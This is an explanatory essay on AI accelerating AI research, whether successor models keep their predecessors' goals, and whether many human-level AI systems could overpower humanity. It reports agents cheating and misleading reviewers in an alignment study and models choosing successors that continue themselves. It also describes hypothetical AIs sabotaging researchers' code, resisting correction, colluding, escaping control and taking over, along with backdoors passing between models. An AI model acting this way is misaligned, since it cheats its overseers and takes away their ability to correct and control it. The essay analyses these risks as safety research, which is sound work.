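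Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

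Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding about bottlenecks matters most for Chollet's argument, but it is among the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz also points out that public models alone would suggest a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

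Benchmarks may exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Both measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The forecast lengths are 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so these findings don't contradict it, but they are a reason for caution about the messier parts of research.

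### What a doubling of progress requires

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a result by Cotra's colleagues at METR.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of computers does not change, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary increase in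 labour may be about tenfold, though it could be considerably more or less.

The tenfold increase is in speed. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. The 100 fast copies and 10,000 slow ones in the example above differ in the same way.

Anthropic's staff say that internal models increase what they get done about 12-fold, but such reports are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also showed that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

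The amount of code that AI writes is also hard to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If its engineers still wrote as much as before, total output would be five times as high, but they may simply be writing less code themselves. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what a rise in code output implies about the speed of research. If other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take up half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double useful output. If code output more than doubles, either AI has sped up the other work too, or the extra code contributes little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

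In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI rose from close to $0 a day in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

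In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

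On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated one day earlier says Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

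### Shorter forecasts

The same week, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. An AI company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with a team of the world's best human researchers. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

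They estimate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. METR measured a rate 1.9 times the old one, and attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI gives about the same figure, 1.72. In all of the group's forecasts three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November was below 4%.

The group extended the recent trend in the models' judgment about which research to pursue, which points to July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report points to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives an earlier median of February 2027 because it also assumes that automation makes further automation faster. The dates are later if the scenarios must also match the much smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

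The METR report was the largest single influence on these forecasts, so they add less to its finding than their number suggests. They also depend on the speed-up continuing to grow, and a doubling of progress does not show that it will. In the growth model, progress accelerates whenever AI adds to research effort, even if λ/β is below 1. For example, if λ is 0.5, β is 1 and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 10, the growth rate jumps to about 3.2 (√10) times its old value. It then falls back to that value as improvements become harder to find, leaving the software about 3.2 times better than it would have been. An explosion would look much the same in the first months. A growth rate that keeps rising after AI has taken over most of the research and computing power has stopped growing faster than usual would be evidence that the loop is strong enough for an explosion.

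### The laboratory as the thing that improves itself

The acceleration that METR measured came from a company in which people decide what to investigate and work with many copies of several AI models, not from a single system. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as using thousands of agents at once to improve their work. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Benjamin Todd, based on a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated, which suggests that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 if the trend continues. People were therefore still leading it in late 2026.

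Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In 2026 the best answer is a laboratory, including its staff, computers and current models. Chollet correctly predicted that a collective like this, and no model alone, would build better AI. But if METR's estimate is even roughly correct, he was wrong to infer that better AI would leave the pace of progress unchanged.

The collective is also much smaller than the civilization he had in mind. Anthropic withheld its evidence to avoid helping its competitors, so a laboratory can speed up without sharing its methods. An intelligence explosion inside one company might involve millions of copies of an AI without a single superintelligence and still leave everyone else as little time to react as Bostrom feared.

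## Whether successors keep the goals of the systems that build them

By late 2026, AI models were doing much of the work of building their successors, which might share their goals or have quite different ones. In the classic argument, a single superintelligence makes sure that every improved version keeps its goal. A population of AI systems could also pass on its tendencies, but without anyone deciding that it should.

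### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), argued that almost any capable agent would try to keep its goals. A change an agent makes to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a better algorithm helps it permanently, while an accidental change to its goal does lasting damage, as judged by its current goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a fault, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent has a reason to prevent this change because its new version would work against everything it cares about now.

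Suppose that such an agent saves one library a year, and that an upgrade would let it save two but has a probability *p* of making it burn two instead. The upgraded version would save a net 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p libraries a year on average, so the agent should upgrade only if *p* is below 25%.

Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately acquire a lasting desire to punish anyone who harms it, because others would then leave it alone.

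### The difficulty of trusting a smarter successor

An agent that wants to pass on its goal still has to find a successor it can trust. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that this is hard because the agent cannot predict what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor would not be any smarter than the agent. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this limit on prediction the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

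Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ states that some action is safe. To trust the successor's proofs without checking each one, the agent would need to prove

□φ → φ

for every such φ, meaning that whatever T proves safe really is safe. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. The agent can therefore trust the successor only about actions that it could have proved safe by itself, which excludes the new ideas that made the successor worth building.

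The agent could instead give its successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But an agent that started ten levels up would run out of weaker systems after ten successors, and each successor would be worse at mathematics than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline, though one method leaves the agent believing that standard mathematics contains a contradiction.

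AI systems in 2026 do not choose their actions by proving theorems, and people trust one another without proofs, so Löb's theorem would not stop a real AI from building a successor. An AI could rely on tests and experience instead. But the Vingean principle also applies to tests, because they cover only some of the situations that a more capable system will meet.

### Salib's case against self-improvement

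In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib uses the classic argument for AI risk to challenge its second step, that AI systems will improve themselves into superintelligence. If superintelligence threatens people because alignment is hard, it also threatens any weaker AI that builds it. An AI that could not align its successor would then have good reason not to build one.

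Copying an AI's goal into its successor may not be enough to make the successor serve that AI's goal. If the goal counts only the paperclips the AI makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal would compete with it for steel. The AI could instead train the successor on the same reward it was trained on, but the successor might learn a different goal from it. Salib describes an experiment in which a system earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect them all. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value bending metal into paperclips could end up with a successor that valued casting them.

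Salib considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: building better AI, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the result. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is hardest. If so, an AI would at some point be able to improve itself and know that this was dangerous, but be unable to make it safe. Salib therefore predicts that progress would plateau at around human level, at least if the decision were left to the AIs. If alignment is easier than he thinks, people could probably solve it too.

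Two objections weaken this argument. An AI could run faster or on more computers without retraining, which seems unlikely to change its goals much. Salib replies that copies might compete with one another and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, but neither problem seems inevitable. An AI could also improve itself gradually and undo any change that altered its goals. On the Alignment Forum, Salib answers that the altered version would want to keep its new goals, so the AI would have to predict the change in goals before modifying itself.

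An AI also does not need certainty to accept an upgrade. The book-loving agent should accept any upgrade with less than a 25% risk, and should tolerate more risk if its developers were going to replace it anyway. If refusing meant it would save no more books, it should accept a risk of up to 50%.

Most importantly, developers may build the successor regardless of what their current AI prefers. Salib concedes this, but suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to obstruct human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. That would slow progress, but secret sabotage by AI systems would already be a serious failure of control.

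Progress did not level off in the two and a half years after Salib wrote, and METR estimated that it had sped up at Anthropic. This suggests that the models of 2026 either lacked lasting goals or did not act on them when companies asked for help with the next model, but it does not refute Salib's reasoning about agents that have such goals. His argument gives some reassurance about a single agent that controls its own development, but very little about a population whose development companies control.

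### How models pass on traits without a plan

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, usually to get a cheap model that behaves like an expensive one. This is called distillation. The student model learns the teacher model's behavior, including habits that nobody meant to copy.

AI systems also grade other models during training. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how companies use both people and AI to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and how the model generalises a set of values from those rewards. The new model learns from what the grader rewards, which may differ from how the grader behaves. For example, if a cautious grader gives higher scores to confident answers, the new model may become overconfident.

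Text about AI can also influence the models later trained on it. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI had low rates of misaligned answers, regardless of which training stage included the text. As AI systems write more of the text that developers collect, they will supply more of its descriptions of AI.

### Experiments with hidden traits

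Models can even pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Then they trained a student, the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal.

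Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% if it was told in both training and testing that it was Qwen, its real name. The effect could disappear if the instructions changed between training and testing. A student told in training that it was ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when told the same in testing, but in only 0.9% when told it was Qwen.

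Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA, but not when they adjusted all the model's weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), did find it after adjusting all the weights of a much smaller model. They also tested how similar the teacher and student have to be for the effect to occur. For each pair, they compared students of a biased teacher with control students of an unbiased one.

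| Teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than every control did | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
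| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none. Its OLMo student models named cats 1.7% of the time after training on numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, compared with 1.5% before.

Abilities can spread in the same way as harmless traits like a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that could count the letters in a word with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model got better at this by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, though it stayed far less accurate than the teacher. A student with a different base model did not improve. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers for particular behaviour, can also spread.

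Traits may change as they pass from a teacher model to its student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could appear in the student as a preference for a similar colour. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's known faults might therefore miss an altered fault.

These results suggest that hidden traits spread most easily among versions of one model. Training a new base model from different starting weights would mostly prevent this transfer, although the new model could still imitate faults visible in its training data. Developers may also be able to detect or block the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. It also cites earlier work in which ignoring a small set of telltale tokens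 during training mostly removed the effect.

### Selection by developers and buyers

Even if each model copied its predecessor with random errors, selection could push the population in one direction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how successfully variants reproduce. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and successful ones get more copies and more imitators.

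*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of people, whatever the system intends. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. Developers would welcome the added intelligence, but people would lose some control over what goes on inside their machines.

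However, developers and buyers choose which AI systems to keep, so selection may be closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by keeping the friendly ones. Similarly, customers avoid an AI that steals from them, and its developer can withdraw it. On this view, selection should make AI systems more useful to people.

Dog breeding also shows the limits of this reply. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs with breathing problems. People select against harmful traits only if they notice them and are harmed by them. A model that hides its mistakes will look better to its users than an equally capable model that reports them. And a company that buys an AI to outbid its rivals has little reason to reject it for harming someone else. Hendrycks's argument is therefore plausible for traits that are hard to see or that harm third parties,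 but much less plausible for traits that annoy the customer.

### AI systems that train their successors

Hao and Ho, in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), asked models to imagine that they had developed a more capable successor and had to decide how to set it up. In 96% of cases, five openly available models chose a successor that followed its human operator.

Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model is, teaching some, for example, that they were their goal and others that they were their whole family of models. The dialogues expressed no preferences or intentions, yet the versions that identified with their goal, preferences or family made the successor a continuation of themselves 43–48% of the time. Versions that identified with their exact weights or with a single running process still chose the operator about 85%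 of the time, perhaps because a new model could not be "them" in that sense.

The answers depended heavily on the options. In another scenario, where the model was the last holder of its preferences and had no option to defer to the operator, even the original models gave the successor their own preferences 98% of the time. These were all multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real training run. They do show that a model's tendency to preserve itself can come from a description of what it is, without the long-term planning in Omohundro's argument.

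Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten faults out of smaller models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, even on tests the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best methods did better on those seven, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

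In an early test of whether an AI can align a more capable successor, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker AI can do much of the known work of aligning a stronger one. But the test covered only the ten faults, and did not look for tendencies that Sonnet 5 might have passed on. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed in the wider study. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead its reviewer.

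Faults are harder to catch when there is no test for them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI gathers the evidence that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could lead to a dangerous system being approved even if no AI tried to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The AIs doing the research may also make the same mistakes as one another because they share weights and training data.

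Such shared mistakes can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose five checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the checks are independent, all five will miss it in one case out of 100,000. If they all miss the same faults, that rises to one case in ten.

### One preserved goal or many small changes

A misaligned agent that preserves its goal would be hard to stop because it would have a reason to hide the goal and resist correction. But because the goal would stay the same, people who discovered it in one version would know what to look for in the others. And if the first version's goals were good, the same tendency to preserve them would protect people.

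Unplanned drift offers no such protection for good goals. If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping the values that people intended, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that those values survive is about 60% after 10 generations and 8% after 50. But people do make repairs, and can do so more easily if no system resists. For example, a company could train a new successor from an older model.

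To reverse a drift in goals, someone would first have to notice it. Each change might be too small to cause alarm, and the AI systems that grade new models might have drifted in the same direction. A company that reversed the drift would also have to give up some capability while its competitors kept theirs. Drift is probably easier to reverse than a goal that an agent defends, but harder to notice in time.

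Drift is also less likely to lead directly to catastrophe. Random changes in many models would mostly produce different faults rather than a shared plan to take power. Selection makes drift more dangerous by favouring the same faults everywhere. Drift could also produce a generation that protects its own goals, even if no earlier one did. From then on, Omohundro's argument would apply to whatever goals that generation happened to have.

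## Whether many human-level systems could overpower humanity

Suppose one generation of AI systems did come to protect a goal that people would reject. A superintelligence might achieve such a goal through plans that no person could anticipate. Systems about as capable as people would lack that advantage, but developers could run a great many of them.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He asked whether AI systems with human-like skills in research and planning could succeed if they coordinated to overthrow humanity, and did not try to show that they would turn against people. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

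The argument starts from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. When training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run copies:

copies = training computation / (computation per second per copy × running time).

In Karnofsky's example, training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. If the training run lasted three months, the same computers could run four times as many copies at once.

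Three hundred million is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. It is about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people.

Karnofsky took his two inputs from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI might need, but neither input is the report's central estimate. He assumes that running a human-level system takes about a tenth of the computation in the central estimate, and that training one takes about ten times as much as the report expected developers to have in 2036. He chose these values to fit an early arrival of human-level AI, and adds that the central assumptions would give even more copies.

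The first copies could then earn money to rent computers for more copies, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky thinks there might soon be billions of them, with an economy of their own at least as big as the human one. He compares this to a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

Keeping AI systems rare would not necessarily help. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of computers but few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In such a world, one system that escaped control would face little competition for computers and could multiply quickly.

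### The calculation with figures from 2026

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any notable model. Figures for the computation needed to run a model are harder to find, but Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that the earlier GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

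To repeat Karnofsky's calculation, suppose that GPT-6 Astra uses as much computation per token as GPT-5 and that each copy writes 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that this is the slowest speed users would accept. Each copy would then need between 3.5 × 10¹² and 2.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, and the computation used for training could run 1.4 to 8.5 million copies for a year.

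Other models would give lower figures. Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*.

| Computing power | Cost of one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example: 10³⁰ operations over a year | 10¹⁴ operations per second | About 317 million |
| Training computation of GPT-6 Astra, over a year | 3.5 × 10¹² to 2.1 × 10¹³ operations per second | 1.4 to 8.5 million |
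| A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, over a year | The same | 150,000 to 900,000 |
| All Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 | 35 tokens per second | 14 to 570 million |

The result for GPT-6 Astra is much smaller than Karnofsky's because training it took about a thousandth of the computation he assumed, while running a copy takes only 5 to 29 times less. Even this result is probably too high, because it leaves out the computation for processing input text before answering and assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train one. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical maximum when running models.

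The last row covers the world's stock of one recent family of chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. The high figure is for short requests, and the low one is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are more typical of an agent in the middle of a long task. Fourteen million is therefore the better figure for agents that plan and carry out complicated tasks. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, which would bring this figure to almost 50 million by the end of 2026.

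On some tasks, a copy of a model is roughly comparable to a human worker. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours of a software engineer's work, so one copy would do the daily work of 0.4 to 4 engineers, but only on tasks that the model can do at all. Using a different method, it estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

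Comparing the number of AIs with the number of people also ignores speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million running at human speed.

The computers of 2026 could therefore run as many human-level systems as a large country has people, but probably not more than there are people in the world. These computers are also divided among many users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among the leading developers, had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The world total was more than 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. OpenAI therefore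 had at most about 12% of the total, and the five leading developers together had about 40%.

So a single developer's models could not overwhelm everyone by numbers alone. They would need help from other AI systems, control of other people's computers, or abilities well above the human level. But small groups have often ruled large populations, and 1.4 to 8.5 million copies is about the size of the US armed forces or a few times larger. Such a group's power would depend mostly on how well its members worked together.

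### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI described the abilities that make a system dangerous. He has also distinguished four ways AI agents could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

| Who holds the advantage | What it takes for people to lose |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | That agent tries to take over. |
| Several agents that are able to coordinate | All the agents whose help is needed try to take over together. |
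| Several agents that act separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at about the same time. |
| Several agents that act separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power, and people do not undo the earlier cases before the later ones. |

The first kind may not require a superintelligence, because Carlsmith counts copies as one agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. He compares them to a person's clones, who are separate agents if the person is selfish, since each looks after itself, but amount to one agent if the person is altruistic, since all want the same things for the world. By this standard, five million human-level copies would be a single agent if they wanted the same future, but not if each wanted to keep itself running. With enough computers, copies that wanted the same future could hold the advantage alone, even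 if none was cleverer than a person.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any agent from getting into this position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. But the rest of the world may need AI to do so. Perhaps only another AI would be fast enough to defend a network against an AI hacker, or able to follow what an advanced AI assistant is doing. If people rely on agents B, C and D to restrain agent A, the four together may be able to take over, so preventing the first kind of advantage can create the second.

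But the four agents might not be able to coordinate, for example if they cannot communicate without people noticing. People could also rely less on AI agents for defence by using ordinary software, AI tools that are not agents, and technologies that favour the defender. Carlsmith still considers this kind of advantage harder to avoid than the first.

Cutting off communication doesn't prevent the third kind. A war or natural disaster could make attempts to seize power more likely to succeed, and many agents might notice this independently. One agent's attempt could also prompt others who hope for a share of the gains or expect people to become stricter if it fails. Copies of one model might simply react alike, a case of correlated failure.

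The fourth kind gives people more time. Suppose that AI agents escape control at a steady rate and that people eventually recapture each one. The average number at large is then

number at large = escapes per year × years needed to recapture each one.

If two agents escape each year and each takes a month to recapture, an average of one-sixth of an agent is at large at any time, so usually there are none. If each recapture takes two years, the average is four. If escapes also rise to 50 a year, the average is 100, and people may no longer have the means to catch up. These numbers are invented, but they show why quick recovery protects against scattered escapes. It does little against the third kind, in which all 50 happen in the same week.

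All four kinds could exist without a single superintelligence, but more has to go wrong for the last three. If one superintelligence has a decisive advantage, a single misaligned system is enough for catastrophe. In a varied population, many systems have to be misaligned and act together or at about the same time. How much safer this makes a population depends on how varied it really is.

### Dependence on people

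People provide the electricity, repairs and new chips that computers need. A population of AI systems that killed off humanity before it could provide these itself would soon stop running. People could also switch off the data centres if they noticed an attempt to take over.

Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would make a takeover harder, but he doubts it would prevent one. AI systems could pay, persuade or threaten people into working for them, and those people could own property and rent computers on the systems' behalf. He also expects companies to have put AI in charge of many machines by then, because it is profitable. The systems would have little reason to reveal themselves early. Karnofsky compares them to people before a revolution, most of whom don't attack the government until they see a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, but points out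 that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly.

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the related objection that only a civilization can take over the world, so there will be no danger until AI has built one. It argues that AI could use the existing civilization. AI would not need its own chip factories while it could run on people's computers, and it could use existing robots and laboratories to build better ones until it no longer needed people.

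The same page argues that a million copies would be running soon after AI systems became capable enough for a million copies to take over. Once computers can do something at all, they can usually do it on a huge scale soon afterwards, as with arithmetic and speech recognition. The 2026 figures support this for the most heavily trained model, since the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra could probably run about a million copies for a year or more, though customers would be using many of them.

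The reply about infrastructure is less convincing for human-level systems. According to the page, it would not be especially hard for a superintelligence to become self-sufficient. Systems no cleverer than people would have to solve the same problems as human engineers, who need years to build an advanced chip factory even with help from suppliers around the world. More copies could speed up the design work, but not physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

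This makes early extinction less likely, but it does not rule out an existential catastrophe. Rulers have usually depended on the labour of the people they ruled. AI systems that controlled weapons, money and communications could keep people working in power stations until they were able to replace them. People would have some bargaining power in the meantime, because they could refuse to work. But they would have to refuse together, and by then they might depend on the same AI systems for food deliveries, payments and hospitals.

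### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

Karnofsky discusses the more hopeful possibility that a balance of power would form because many companies and governments have AI. He thinks this balance would not help if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with one another. The total strength of the AI systems would then matter, not how it was divided among owners.

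Drexler thinks people can prevent such cooperation. In 2019, he listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder. He repeated the list in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), with communication as a separate item.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| There are few systems. | There are many systems. |
| The plan works even if some do not join. | The plan fails unless all of them join. |
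| The systems have similar histories and goals. | The systems are diverse, and some have opposing goals. |
| Any two systems can communicate freely. | Information passes through a few limited channels. |
| The systems decide repeatedly and see what the others do. | Each system decides once and sees little of what others do. |
| All of them know that these conditions hold. | They lack knowledge of the situation they are in. |

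Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Someone who wants good answers will ask several different systems and have others look for mistakes. It is natural to give each system only the information it needs, and to use a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems. In the arrangement he recommends, some systems propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from competing systems, specialised agents carry out small steps, and other systems monitor the results. None of these systems has to be trustworthy, because any one critic could expose a deception.

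Critics that always make the same decisions are no better than a single critic, so Drexler's argument depends much more on having different critics than on having many.

Yudkowsky has replied that if 20 entities are much smarter than people and can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can get them to betray one another. They would find a way to cooperate that nobody had thought of. They would not need to share a goal to cooperate. Two AIs that each wanted the whole world for a different purpose might both rather defeat humanity and toss a coin for the world than let people switch them off.

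Drexler answers that rejecting a promising method requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. In his 2019 report, he adds that systems clever enough to infer that similar systems exist would also infer that specialised critics unlike them exist, and would see that colluding was risky.

The dispute depends on the systems' abilities and goals, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability *s* if all *n* systems join, the winners draw lots for control of the world, and a single informer can stop the takeover. If the systems have different goals, each has an *s*/*n* chance of getting what it wants. An AI would do better to inform on the others if people could credibly promise it something it values more than that chance.

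| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Two rivals | Twenty rivals | Twenty copies with one shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% | 100% |

*The smallest reward that would make informing worthwhile, as a share of everything the system wants.*

People would have to offer much less to rival systems near human level than to superintelligences, because the superintelligences would be almost certain to succeed. They would have to offer more to copies with one shared goal, which do not have to draw lots. The illustration assumes that a system values a share of the world in proportion to its size, that failure leaves it with nothing, and that it believes people's promises. Yudkowsky argues that very capable AIs could predict one another well enough to cooperate, but that people could not predict them well enough to join that cooperation.

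Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weakest for human-level systems. He has said he could believe in keeping relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but asks what people would do with them before someone built stronger ones. Drexler would use them to design and test defences in advance, so that whatever stronger systems planned would have little effect. This might work if defence is easier than attack and the weaker systems arrive early enough.

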